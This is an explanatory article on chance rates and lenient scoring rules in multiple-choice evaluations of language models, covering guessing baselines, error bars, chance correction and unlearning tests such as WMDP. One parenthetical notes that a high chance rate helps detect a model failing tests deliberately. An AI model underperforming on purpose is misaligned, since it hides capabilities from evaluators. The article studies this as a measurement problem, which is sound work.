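# Chance baselines and lenient scoring in multiple-choice AI evaluations

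## Multiple-choice scoring and the chance rate

A multiple-choice test asks a responder, such as a student, a volunteer in a psychology experiment or a large language model, to pick an answer from a fixed list. Because the right answer is on the list, a responder who knows nothing will sometimes pick it. With four options per question, blind guessing scores about 25%. A raw score therefore means little unless we know what guessing would have scored. This chance rate depends on the number of options and on how the tester turns answers into points. Lenient scoring, such as accepting any of several answers or the best of several attempts, raises it. Psychologists faced the same problem in experiments on perception, taste and telepathy long before anyone tested a language model.

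*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. The US Army adopted the format for intelligence testing three years later. By Balepur et al.'s count, 71% of the tasks that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023 were multiple choice, although users rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

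### What the responder may answer, and what earns credit

A *trial* is one question put to one responder once. The answers the responder can choose from are the *options*. The option that the test's writers marked as correct is the *keyed answer*, and the others are *distractors*. For example, the question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" could have the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide, with B as the keyed answer.

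When a language model takes a multiple-choice test, the tester has to decide what counts as its pick, because the model doesn't mark an answer on paper as a person does. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so its response to an item is a set of preferences over all the options, as *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) points out. One common procedure discards most of this information by finding which of the letters A to D has the highest probability and checking only that letter against the key. Some letter always has the highest probability, so a model scored this way cannot leave a question blank.

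That restriction is part of the response rule, which sets what the responder may answer, while the scoring rule sets what earns credit. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows this distinction from educational testing, where teachers have tried many combinations of the two rules, and applies several of them to language models. The table gives four combinations and the average score a guesser would get under each on a four-option item.

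| Scheme | What the responder may answer | What earns credit | Guesser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number right | One option | 1 for the keyed answer, 0 otherwise | 0.25 |
| Negative marking | One option, or none | 1 for the keyed answer, −1/3 for a distractor, 0 for abstaining | 0 |
| Elimination | Any options that seem wrong | The share of distractors struck out, or 0 for striking out the keyed answer | 0.25 or 0.33 |
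| Answer until correct | One option at a time, with word of each miss | 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 for success on the first, second, third or fourth try | 0.50 |

Under elimination, a guesser who eliminates one option at random keeps the keyed answer three times in four and then scores 1/3, for an average of 0.25. Eliminating two options keeps it half the time and then scores 2/3, for an average of 0.33. Under answer-until-correct, a guesser who never repeats a rejected option is equally likely to succeed on any of the four tries, so the average is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4, or 0.5. On the same questions with the same key, a score of 0.45 would therefore be well above guessing under elimination but below it under answer-until-correct.

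The choice of scoring method also affects how models rank. Across 31 language models and three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), *Check The Scoreboard* reports that elimination and answer-until-correct scoring changed the ranking more than rewording the instructions did. Negative marking left the ranking mostly unchanged.

### The chance rate

The *chance rate* is the expected score, under a stated scoring rule, of a responder who guesses uniformly at random. It depends on the whole set-up, so a question alone is not enough to determine it.

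Even guessing "uniformly" can mean more than one thing. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark for computer-security analysis, includes questions with six options, any number of which may be right, and gives credit only for selecting exactly the right set. A guesser who first draws the number of options to select, from one to six with equal probability, averages 1.74%. A guesser who always selects two averages 2.9%, because two is the most common number of right answers. A guesser who treats all 63 possible selections as equally likely would average 1/63, or 1.59%. These differences are small in points, but the largest figure is nearly double the smallest, so a tester who publishes a chance rate for such a test should say which guessing method it assumes.

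Changing the set-up can also lower the chance rate while the questions stay the same. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions into one list. With five four-option questions, the responder matches each question to one of 20 answers, so the chance rate per question falls from 25% to 5%.

When items have different numbers of options, the chance rate for the whole test is the average of the items' individual chance rates. Averaging the numbers of options first always gives a baseline that is too low. For example, if half the items have two options and half have six, the average is four options, which suggests a baseline of 25%. But a guesser will on average get 1/2 of the two-option items and 1/6 of the six-option items right, for an overall score of 33%.

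In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) calculated a chance rate of 28% for multiple-choice exam questions from Tel Aviv University. The two small models they tested scored 22% and 31% on these questions, and they judged neither score to be significantly above guessing. With a careless baseline of 25%, the second model's lead over guessing would have looked twice as large. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art, goes further and corrects each single-answer item for its own chance rate before averaging.

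When items are worth different numbers of points, a test's chance rate is the average of the items' chance rates, weighted by points. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) calculates this rate for each subject in Vietnam's national examinations. The mathematics paper is worth 10 points. A guesser expects 0.75 of the 3 points for four-option questions, 1.225 of the 4 points for groups of true-or-false statements, and none of the 3 points for short written answers, for a chance rate of 19.75%. History has no short-answer part and twice as many four-option questions, so its chance rate is higher, at 27.25%.

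### How far guessing scatters

The chance rate is the average score from guessing, and any one run of guesses can land above or below it. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, object that evaluators treat it as a single fixed number. The number of lucky guesses follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. For n items with chance rate p, the standard error of a guesser's score (its typical distance from the chance rate) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

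On a test of 100 four-option items, the standard error of a guesser's score is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75/100, or about 4.3 percentage points. A score of 30% is weak evidence of knowledge because it is little more than one standard error above the 25% chance rate, and a guesser scores at least that high about 15% of the time. A score of 40% is strong evidence, since fewer than one guesser in a thousand would reach it.

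Both verdicts depend on the length of the test. On 20 items, a guesser reaches 40% about one time in ten. On 1,000 items, the standard error shrinks to 1.4 points, and a guesser is very unlikely to reach even 30%. Short tests also make the usual error bars less reliable, because these assume that scores follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that assumption for tests of fewer than a few hundred items (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples). For a pure guesser, one can avoid the assumption by adding up the exact binomial probabilities, as in the 20-item figure above.

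### One item under three rules

Most scoring rules for right and wrong answers fall into three families, and the question about the atmosphere can illustrate each one. A responder might rule out argon and carbon dioxide but be unable to decide between oxygen and nitrogen.

Under a *single-answer rule*, the responder gives one answer, which counts only if it matches the key. The undecided responder answers oxygen and gets no credit. The chance rate is 25%.

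An *any-match rule* is more lenient because it counts a trial as correct if at least one of several answers, attempts or pairings matches. For example, if the responder may name two different gases, answering "oxygen and nitrogen" gets full credit. Guessing two of the four options at random includes the key half the time, so the chance rate doubles from 25% to 50%, even though the question, options and key are unchanged.

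An *all-match rule* gives credit only if every part of the answer is right. The tester might split the item into four yes-or-no questions, one for each gas, and require four correct replies. Our responder says yes to oxygen and nitrogen and no to the other two, and fails with three out of four right. A guesser tossing a coin for each reply succeeds one time in sixteen, or 6.25%. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) split five-option items into five yes-or-no questions each in a test of models that take images as well as text, which cut the chance rate per item from 20% to about 3%.

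A model's score can differ considerably between strict and lenient scoring of the same test. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skill, includes questions with several right answers. Every model scored higher on these questions when an incomplete selection of right options earned half credit. The researchers infer that models tend to miss some right options more often than they choose wrong ones. They may well be right, but half credit also raises the score expected from guessing, and the increase in the raw score combines the two effects.

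The rule is easy to overlook when a tester runs each question several times. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds measures something different from taking the majority answer or the average over attempts. In its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network of government evaluation bodies NAAIMES tells evaluators to document which method they used.

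### Two opposite uses in AI safety

Multiple choice is practical for research on dangerous capabilities because a program can grade thousands of answers without an expert reading them. It also suits models that have not been trained for conversation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose it as a "standardized and scalable" measure of such models' knowledge, while acknowledging that the format has known limitations.

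The best-known test of this kind is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote four-option questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that an attacker might need to answer. The test has 4,157 questions in one version of the paper and 3,668 in the conference version. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the hazardous material or leads up to it, so that the researchers could publish the test without giving instructions for an attack. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into useful help.

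WMDP was designed to test whether a model has hazardous knowledge and whether unlearning, a procedure for removing that knowledge, has worked. A score well above chance is evidence that the model has the knowledge, and a score near chance is the hoped-for result after unlearning. Papers on unlearning such as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) therefore treat lower accuracy on WMDP as better, and the former gives 25% as the level of random guessing.

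Li and colleagues' own unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the security questions, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They describe the results as nearly random, which is fair for security. But the biology part has more than 1,000 questions, so 29.3% is over three standard errors above the 25% chance rate, and luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The model may have kept some of its knowledge, or the wording of the options may have revealed some answers.

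A baseline that is too high causes a different error in each of the two jobs. In the first, the tester misses a real capability because the model's score looks like guessing. In the second, the tester certifies a removal that did not happen. This can happen when a tester tightens the scoring rule but keeps the old baseline. Suppose a test switches to four yes-or-no questions per item, all of which must be answered correctly, and a model then gets 15 of 100 items right. That score is below the old 25% baseline, but it is more than three standard errors above the true chance rate of 6.25%.

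A baseline that is too low produces false alarms. If a tester allowed two answers per four-option question, a model that knew nothing would score about 50%. Someone who still compared the score with 25% would report a dangerous capability when testing for one, and a failed removal when testing whether knowledge had been removed.

A correctly calculated chance rate can still be the wrong target. A score of 25% is the right target for unlearning only if every question tests the knowledge that the researchers wanted to remove, and there are reasons to doubt that for WMDP. *SHRED* (2026) compared the correct answers with the texts that are supposed to contain the hazardous knowledge. Only 46% of the security answers shared at least one longer keyword with those texts, and many of the matches were coincidental.

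*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters reviewed 128 of the security questions and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. The model in that experiment scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score about 30%. It scored 37% after unlearning, which may not mean that unlearning failed, even though the target was 25%, because a model that answered all 20 harmless questions correctly and guessed on the rest would also score 37%.

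## Counting a trial correct when any of several answers matches

An any-match rule counts a trial as correct if at least one of the responder's answers is among those the tester accepts. The single-answer rule is the special case in which the responder gives one answer and the tester accepts one. Giving or accepting additional answers can turn a miss into a hit but not the reverse, so a more lenient rule cannot lower anyone's score, including a guesser's.

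### Extra keys, extra guesses and pairings

A tester can score leniently by accepting more than one answer to a question. If the question is "Which of these is a noble gas?" and the options are helium, argon, oxygen and nitrogen, both helium and argon are correct, and it would be unfair to accept only one.

The tester can also allow more guesses, either by letting the responder name two options or by running a language model several times and counting the trial correct if any run succeeds. The second method is scored with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

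Scoring a matching task can also be lenient if one correct pair is enough for the whole trial to count as correct. Suppose a responder has to match four descriptions to four pictures, and the trial counts as a success if at least one description is matched to its own picture. Only 9 of the 24 possible matchings get every description wrong, so a guesser succeeds 62.5% of the time, although each description has only a 25% chance of being matched correctly. Adding more descriptions and pictures doesn't help, because the guesser's success rate stays near 63%.

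Matching five questions to one pooled list of 20 answers, as in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, is harder to do by guessing than answering five separate four-option questions. If each answer can be used only once, a random matching gets all five right once in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 tries, or about 1.9 million, compared with once in 1,024 for the separate questions. If a trial counts as correct with at least one right answer, guessers succeed 22.5% of the time with the pooled list and 76% of the time with separate questions.

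### The chance rate for distinct guesses

Suppose an item has k options, of which the tester accepts j, and a guesser picks m different options at random. Write C(k, m) for the number of ways to choose m things from k. The guesser has C(k, m) possible selections, all equally likely. A selection misses only if every pick falls among the k − j options that the tester doesn't accept, and there are C(k − j, m) selections like that. So the chance rate is

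1 − C(k − j, m) / C(k, m).

With four options, there are six possible pairs of guesses. If the tester accepts one key, three of the six pairs contain it, so the chance rate is 50%. If the tester accepts two keys, five of the six pairs contain at least one of them, so the chance rate is 83.3%. The table shows the chance rates for all the small cases.

| Four-option item | One guess | Two guesses | Three guesses |
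|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted key | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Two accepted keys | 50% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Three accepted keys | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The table is symmetric because swapping j and m leaves the formula unchanged. Accepting a second answer therefore raises the chance score exactly as much as allowing a second guess. Doing both raises it far more than doing either alone, and once the number of guesses exceeds the number of unaccepted options, at least one guess must be correct.

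An all-match rule makes the same item much harder to guess. If two of the four options are right and the guesser has to pick exactly those two, the chance rate is one in six, or 16.7%, instead of 83.3%. *MyCulture* (2025), a test of knowledge about Malaysian culture, uses the general version of this figure, 1/C(k, j), to argue that its questions are hard to guess. It makes a mistake, however, when every option is right. For four right answers, it gives a chance rate of 1 in 24, which is the chance of putting them in one particular order. A guesser who has to select all four options, in any order, is certain to succeed.

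The gap between the two rules widens on longer lists. The malware questions in *CyberSOCEval* offer up to ten answers, and models scored between 23% and 34% on them under its all-match rule. On a ten-option question with three right answers, a guesser who picks three at random has a 1 in 120 chance of matching all of them, so these scores are far above guessing. If one right pick were enough, the same guesser would succeed 70.8% of the time.

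### Guesses that repeat or depend on each other

The formula assumes that the guesser never names the same option twice, but a language model that answers the same question in two separate runs can repeat an answer. Two independent guesses at a four-option item are both wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so at least one is right with probability 43.75%. This is lower than the 50% for distinct guesses because the second guess repeats the first a quarter of the time.

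*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) examines how often a guesser would get at least p of M repeated answers right. The any-match rule uses p = 1, and the all-match rule uses p = M. With ten independent guesses at a five-option item, the chance of getting at least one right is 89%, at least six 0.6%, and all ten about one in ten million. The tester's choice of p can therefore make guessing succeed usually or almost never.

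Repeated answers from one responder are rarely independent, though. Suppose a tester asks each four-option question in two wordings and counts the pair correct if either answer is right. If each answer alone is right 25% of the time, the pair's rate is 25% + 25% minus the rate at which both are right, since adding the two rates counts those trials twice. A responder who always gives the same answer to both wordings is right on both 25% of the time, so the pair scores 25%. If the two answers are never right together, the pair scores 50%. For yes-or-no questions, where each answer alone is right half the time, the pair scores between 50% and 100%.

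The chance rate for a pair of guesses depends on how often the two differ, even when the responder guesses uniformly each time. A tester can calculate the share of trials on which they differ, d, from the responder's answers. If the key is drawn at random from k options, two identical answers have a 1/k chance of including the correct one, and two different answers have a 2/k chance. The pair's chance rate is therefore (1 + d)/k. For independent guesses at a four-option item, d is 0.75, so the chance rate is 43.75%. A responder with no knowledge who changes its answer on only 10% of items has a chance rate of 27.5%. The formula underestimates the chance rate for a model that knows some of the answers, because the model will repeat itself on what it knows and vary more on what it guesses.

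In the extreme case, a responder answers yes once and no once to every statement. One of the two answers always matches, so the responder scores 100% under an any-match rule, 0% under an all-match rule, and 50% if the two answers are averaged. A real model could behave like this if it always picks the first option and the tester asks each question twice, swapping the order of yes and no. A tester using the any-match rule would then report that the model knew every statement.

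### Items with more than one right answer

Even so, leniency is sometimes the fairer rule. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) consider whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might answer no, taking the word as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers football fan, while a Dutch reader might answer yes, knowing it as a slur from the Second World War. The question doesn't specify which meaning is intended, so an answer key that lists only one answer will mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

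Guerdan and colleagues call an item *indeterminate* if it has more than one correct response. This may happen because context is missing, as here, or because a term such as "derogatory" has no sharp boundary. They propose collecting every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation and crediting a model if its answer is in that set. This is an any-match rule with extra answer keys. In a simulation, the usual method of reducing human ratings to one label per item underestimated how well the model did, and the error grew with the share of indeterminate items. Deleting these items is a poor option for safety tests because they need to include judgments about harm, which many people regard as inherently subjective.

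The underestimate arises because an indeterminate item gives a model more ways to be right, but it gives a guesser the same advantage. On the Cheesehead item, both answers are acceptable, so even a random guess is always correct.

Suppose 40 of 100 yes-or-no items are unclear, and a lenient key accepts either answer on them. A guesser expects to get all 40 right plus half of the other 60, for a score of 70%. With one label per item, the same guesser expects 50%. A model that judges all 60 clear items correctly and matches the single label on half of the unclear ones scores 80% with single labels and 100% with the lenient key. The model deserves full marks, but the lenient key has raised its score and the guesser's by the same 20 points. If a tester switches to the lenient key but keeps 50% as the baseline, every model's margin over the baseline will include 20 points that guessing would also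 earn.

Finding every acceptable answer to every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest reporting a range, which a tester can calculate from partial knowledge. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right when scored with single labels, and the tester knows only that about 40% of the items are indeterminate. All 30 misses might be on those items, so the true score could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. If the tester also knows which items are indeterminate, for example because human raters disagreed on them, the tester can count the misses on those items. If there are 18, the range narrows to 70% to 88%. The guesser's score should also be reported as a range.

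The same problem affects the choice of *judge models*, language models that grade the output of other models in place of people. Developers usually pick a judge by checking how often it agrees with human raters, and both the judge and the raters have to choose one answer per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this discards important information about which answers each rater finds acceptable. Two raters may both think that yes and no are reasonable answers, but if one picks yes and the other no, they appear to disagree even though they hold the same view of the item. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the full sets of acceptable answers cannot be recovered from such forced choices unless the instructions settle every doubtful case, for instance by offering a "maybe" for items where both answers are reasonable.

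They also found that judge models differ widely in how they settle doubtful cases. When a judge had called a summary not fluent in a forced choice, the estimated probability that it would still include "fluent" among the reasonable answers ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. These differences can change which judge looks best. In a test on toxic comments with eight commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the human forced choices. Mistral Small ranked second to last on that measure but first when the researchers compared sets of reasonable answers. The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, reports that judges picked by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges picked by comparing sets.

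The size of that gap depends on an assumption about how people settle doubtful cases. The researchers had only forced choices from the human raters, so they simulated the humans' sets of reasonable answers under a range of such assumptions. The disagreement among the models is better established, since the researchers asked the models for both forced choices and sets of reasonable answers.

To compare judges with people, Guerdan and colleagues prefer a measure that takes the probability that each side includes each option and averages the squared differences. They do not recommend an any-match rule, which would give a perfect score to a judge that calls every answer reasonable, because such a judge would always share an answer with the human raters. Their preferred measure penalises that judge whenever the raters rule an option out.

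### Leniency chosen before or after the answers

The chance rates so far hold only if the tester fixed the accepted answers before seeing the responses. If a tester adds a second accepted option to each four-option item in advance, the chance rate is 50%. If the tester instead waits for the responses and adds whichever option the responder chose, the chance rate is 100%. Both answer keys list at most two options per item, so a reader who saw only the final keys could not tell which method the tester used.

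Real cases are milder. A tester reads through the wrong answers, finds that some were defensible and marks them correct. If the tester accepts a fifth of a guesser's misses, the guesser's score on four-option items rises from 25% to 40% (25% + 0.2 × 75%). The fraction accepted can't be calculated in advance because it depends on how generous the tester feels. The procedure is also one-sided, since few testers check the hits for right answers that the responder reached for the wrong reason. Telepathy researchers face the same temptation, because they can widen the definition of a hit after seeing the results.

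Some answer keys are wrong, and testers often discover this only from the responses. To correct a key without inflating the score, a tester can review every item blind to the responders' answers and apply the new key to all responders. The original score should stay on record. It also helps to run random guesses through the whole procedure, including the review, and use the resulting score as the baseline.

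### Lenient grading of free text

A question with no list of options has a chance rate near zero, because a random string of words will almost never match the answer. Graders still need to be lenient, since "N2" and "nitrogen gas" are both right if the key is "nitrogen". They may accept synonyms, give credit for a partly correct list or ask a language model whether the answer agrees with the key. A guesser's score then depends on how often the grader accepts a wrong answer.

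In *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how to test whether a result depends on strict grading. They gave a model questions about 240 flowcharts in three forms: the image, a text description that a model had extracted from the image, and the chart's source data as text. A typical question asked which boxes directly follow a given box. The model had to name exactly the right boxes, but capitalization, spacing and order did not matter. It answered 87% of the questions correctly from the source data, 27% to 29% from the image (a few responses were missing) and 23% from the extracted text.

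Zhang and colleagues had fixed their main scoring rule and analysis before looking at these charts. Afterwards they regraded the same answers with two lenient rules and labelled this a later check. One rule was the *F1 score*, which for two lists is twice the number of shared names divided by the combined length of the lists. The other gave full credit if the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names across both lists, was at least 0.5. Scores rose, but the order of the three conditions stayed the same under both rules, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance.

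In one of their questions, the right answer is "Legal Review of Claims" and "Loss Prevention". A response that names only the first fails the strict rule but passes the Jaccard rule with a similarity of 1/2, and its F1 score is 0.67. A response with one right and one wrong name fails both rules, with a Jaccard similarity of 1/3 and an F1 score of 0.5. An any-match rule would give both responses full credit, and would do the same for a response that listed every box in the chart. Rules based on overlap are therefore safer, because they penalize wrong extra names.

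Lenient rules still raise the score from guessing. The box names are printed in the chart, so the question is effectively multiple choice with a long list of options. Suppose a question asks about one box in a ten-box chart, and two of the other nine are correct answers. A guesser who names two boxes has a 1 in 36 chance (2.8%) of satisfying the strict rule, while a guesser who names one box has a 2 in 9 chance (22%) of passing the Jaccard threshold. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the three conditions, which all used the same questions and rules, but anyone testing whether a model can read the charts at all would need the higher baseline.

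Even under the lenient rules, Zhang and colleagues required exact answers to questions about how two boxes are related. The expected answer to 124 of these questions was "connectedTo", a label taken from the source data. When they spot-checked the images, they found such links with no label printed on them. The model got 123 of the 124 right from the source data but none from the image or the extracted text, where it could hardly have guessed the expected word. Without these questions, the scores would be about 85% from the source data, 33% to 35% from the image and 28% from the extracted text. Removing them doesn't change the order either, but it narrows the gap between source data and image by several points.

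Language models used as graders can be more lenient than either of these rules. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to sound warmer and found that they made more factual errors. They instructed the grader, GPT-4o, to mark a response correct if "ANY part" of it agreed with the key, and incorrect only if it matched a known wrong answer or contradicted the right one. This is an any-match rule applied to the parts of a single response. If a model answered the question about the atmosphere with "probably oxygen, or else nitrogen", the grader could accept the response because it contains the right answer, or reject it because it also contains a wrong one.

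Ibrahim and colleagues compared the GPT-4o grader's judgments with those of two of the authors on 235 responses. The grader agreed with one author 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%, while the two authors agreed with each other 95.7% of the time. Because both authors used the same lenient criteria as the grader, the check suggests that GPT-4o followed its instructions reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers those instructions let through.

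One way to estimate that number is to grade each response against the key to a different question. Any response that passes is a false match. The share of false matches is a lower limit for the guessing floor, the score that a responder without the tested knowledge actually reaches. It is a lower limit because a wrong answer to the right question usually resembles the key more than an answer to a different question does.

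In the study of warm models, the lenient rule could also have distorted the comparison, since longer responses have more parts that might match. The warm models' responses averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the original models, so the rule may have put the warm models at a disadvantage. Ibrahim and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower, which comes to less than half a point over the 143-character difference. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher than the originals', and still 7.0 points higher after the researchers adjusted for length.

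## How the scoring rule changes the signal above chance

A lenient rule usually raises a guesser's score more than an expert's, because someone who already knows the answer gains nothing from a second guess. The expert's lead over the guesser can therefore shrink even when both scores rise.

### The know-or-guess model

To work out how much the lead shrinks, we need an assumption about what responders do when they don't know an answer. The simplest is the *know-or-guess model*, in which a responder either knows the answer to an item or guesses uniformly at random, with nothing in between. Suppose a responder knows the answers to a share p of the items. It gets all of those right, and it gets the other 1 − p right at the chance rate c. So

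score = p + (1 − p)c.

Subtracting the chance rate leaves the gap above chance:

gap = p + (1 − p)c − c = p(1 − c).

If a responder knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it scores 20% + 80% × 25% = 40% with one guess per item, which is 15 points above chance. With two guesses per item, it scores 60%, but chance rises to 50%, so the gap shrinks to 10 points. A tester who allowed two guesses but kept the 25% baseline would report a gap of 35 points instead of 10.

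The same mistake can make pure guessing look like a signal. A guesser who gets 50 of 100 items right with two guesses each would appear to be almost six standard errors above a chance rate of 25%. If that were the correct chance rate, luck would produce such a score less than once in ten million tests. A longer test makes the false signal look stronger. On 1,000 items, the same guesser would appear to be 18 standard errors above chance.

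Dividing the gap by 1 − c gives p. This is the *chance-corrected score*, (score − chance rate)/(1 − chance rate), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. In the example, it is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2 with one guess and 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 with two. A tester can therefore compare corrected scores across scoring rules, as long as the know-or-guess model holds.

### How many trials a small signal needs

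Correction does not restore the precision that a lenient rule loses. For the expected gap p(1 − c) to be z times a guesser's standard error, the square root of c(1 − c)/n, the test needs

n = (z²/p²) × c/(1 − c)

trials. The last factor is 1/3 when the chance rate is 25% and 1 when it is 50%, so allowing a second guess triples the number of trials. For a responder who knows 10% of the answers, a gap of two standard errors takes 133 trials with one guess per item, 400 with two and 1,200 with three. Half of such responders would still fall short of two standard errors through bad luck. A careful tester would plan for a longer test, but the ratio between the rules would stay about the same.

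Small signals are expensive under any rule, because halving p quadruples n. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an unlearning procedure has left a model with 5% of the hazardous knowledge. The formula gives 533 four-option items with one guess each and 1,600 with two, so a 1,000-item test would be long enough under the first rule and too short under the second. (A high chance rate does help when the tester suspects deliberate failure, since it leaves more room below chance.)

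### Partial knowledge

The know-or-guess model leaves out partial knowledge, like that of the responder who was torn between oxygen and nitrogen. A responder that can rule out two wrong options on every four-option item scores 50% with one guess and 100% with two. The lenient rule therefore widens the gap above chance from 25 to 50 percentage points. On 100 items, the result rises from 5.8 to 10 standard errors above chance.

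The table compares this responder with two others. The numbers in brackets are chance-corrected scores.

| Responder on a four-option test | One guess (chance 25%) | Two guesses (chance 50%) | Three guesses (chance 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 20% of the answers, guesses the rest | 40% (0.20) | 60% (0.20) | 80% (0.20) |
| Rules out one distractor on every item | 33% (0.11) | 67% (0.33) | 100% (1.00) |
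| Rules out two distractors on every item | 50% (0.33) | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |

Only the first row fits the know-or-guess model. In the last row, the same knowledge gives a corrected score of 0.33 under one rule and 1.00 under another. It would give 0.20 if the tester split each item into four yes-or-no questions and required all four to be right. A responder who tosses a coin for each of the two remaining options would then pass 25% of the time, against a chance rate of 6.25%. Chance correction sets guessing to zero under each rule, but the same corrected score can still reflect different knowledge under different rules.

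Scoring a test under two rules can show which kind of knowledge a responder has. On four-option questions with one guess each, a responder who knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest scores 50% on average, and so does one who always rules out two wrong options and guesses between the others. With two guesses, the first scores 67% and the second 100%. Perception researchers ask for second choices for this reason, and they often replace the know-or-guess model with d-prime, which treats evidence as a matter of degree.

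*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* measures how much accuracy drops when separate four-option questions are replaced by a pooled list of answers. It calls this drop the *elimination credit*, reasoning that a model that recognizes the right answer will still choose it, while a model that picked the least implausible of four options may now find a more tempting one. But some of the drop comes from random guessing. A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 40% with four options and about 24% with 20 pooled answers, a drop of 16 points without any elimination. Correcting both scores for chance before comparing them would remove that part.

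### Correcting benchmark scores and agreement

Several AI benchmarks now report chance-corrected scores, but not all in the same way. *MuseBench* corrects each item separately, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, extends this to items with several fields that must all be right. It multiplies the fields' chance rates to get the chance rate for the item. An item with two yes-or-no fields and one choice among four has a chance rate of 1/16, so a wrong answer scores −1/15.

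A tester could instead average the raw scores and correct the average once, which can give a different result. The earlier test had equal numbers of two-option and six-option items and a chance rate of 33%. A model that knows every two-option answer and guesses on the rest gets 58% right, for a corrected score of 0.375. A model that knows only the six-option answers and guesses on the rest gets 75% right, for a corrected score of 0.625. Correcting item by item gives 0.5 in both cases, which is the share of answers each model knows.

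Either method depends on having the right chance rate. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on data from industrial robots, corrects scores on all its structured questions so that it can average different formats. A raw score of 50% is no better than guessing on its true-or-false sets but well above guessing on four-option items. For questions that ask for a forecast of the robot's path, the researchers derived a chance rate of 25% by assuming that guesses are spread evenly over the possible range. A simple baseline with no language model then scored 37.2% after correction, which implies a raw score of about 53%. The researchers attribute this to the smooth motion of robots, which means that a forecast that continues the recent path often lands within the accepted margin. A model with a raw score of 60% would get a corrected score of 47% if the chance rate were 25%, but only 15% if the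 baseline's 53% were used instead.

Researchers use the same formula to measure agreement between two graders, replacing the score with the observed agreement rate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies it to models that judge their own answers, with a baseline of 1/2 for yes-or-no judgments and 1/5 for questions with five options. An agreement rate of 80% becomes 0.60 with the 1/2 baseline and 0.75 with the 1/5 baseline.

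Those baselines assume that every label is equally likely, which is often wrong for graders. Suppose two graders each mark a random 90% of answers as correct without reading them. They will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and correcting for a 50% baseline would give them a score of 0.64, though they agree only by chance. *Cohen's kappa* instead calculates chance agreement from how often each grader uses each label, which gives these two graders a kappa of about 0.

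*Scott's pi* is similar to kappa but first averages the two graders' label rates, so it is lower when the graders differ in strictness. If one grader marks 90% of answers as correct, the other marks 50%, and they agree on 60%, kappa is 0.20 and pi is 0.05.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used pi to test multiple choice itself in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They had a rule-based checker grade a small model's freely written answers to the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, then measured how well other ways of grading the model agreed with the checker. Multiple-choice versions of the questions reached a pi of only 0.26, and 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options but wrong without them. Lucky guesses and partial knowledge would both produce such errors. When a language model instead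 compared the written answers with the reference answers, pi rose to between 0.97 and 0.98.

### Formula scoring in examinations

The penalty of 1/(K − 1) for a wrong answer is a century old. According to Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, William McCall proposed scoring two-option items as right answers minus wrong answers in 1920, and Karl Holzinger extended the idea to any number of options in 1924. For R right answers, W wrong answers and n options per item, the score is

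R − W/(n − 1).

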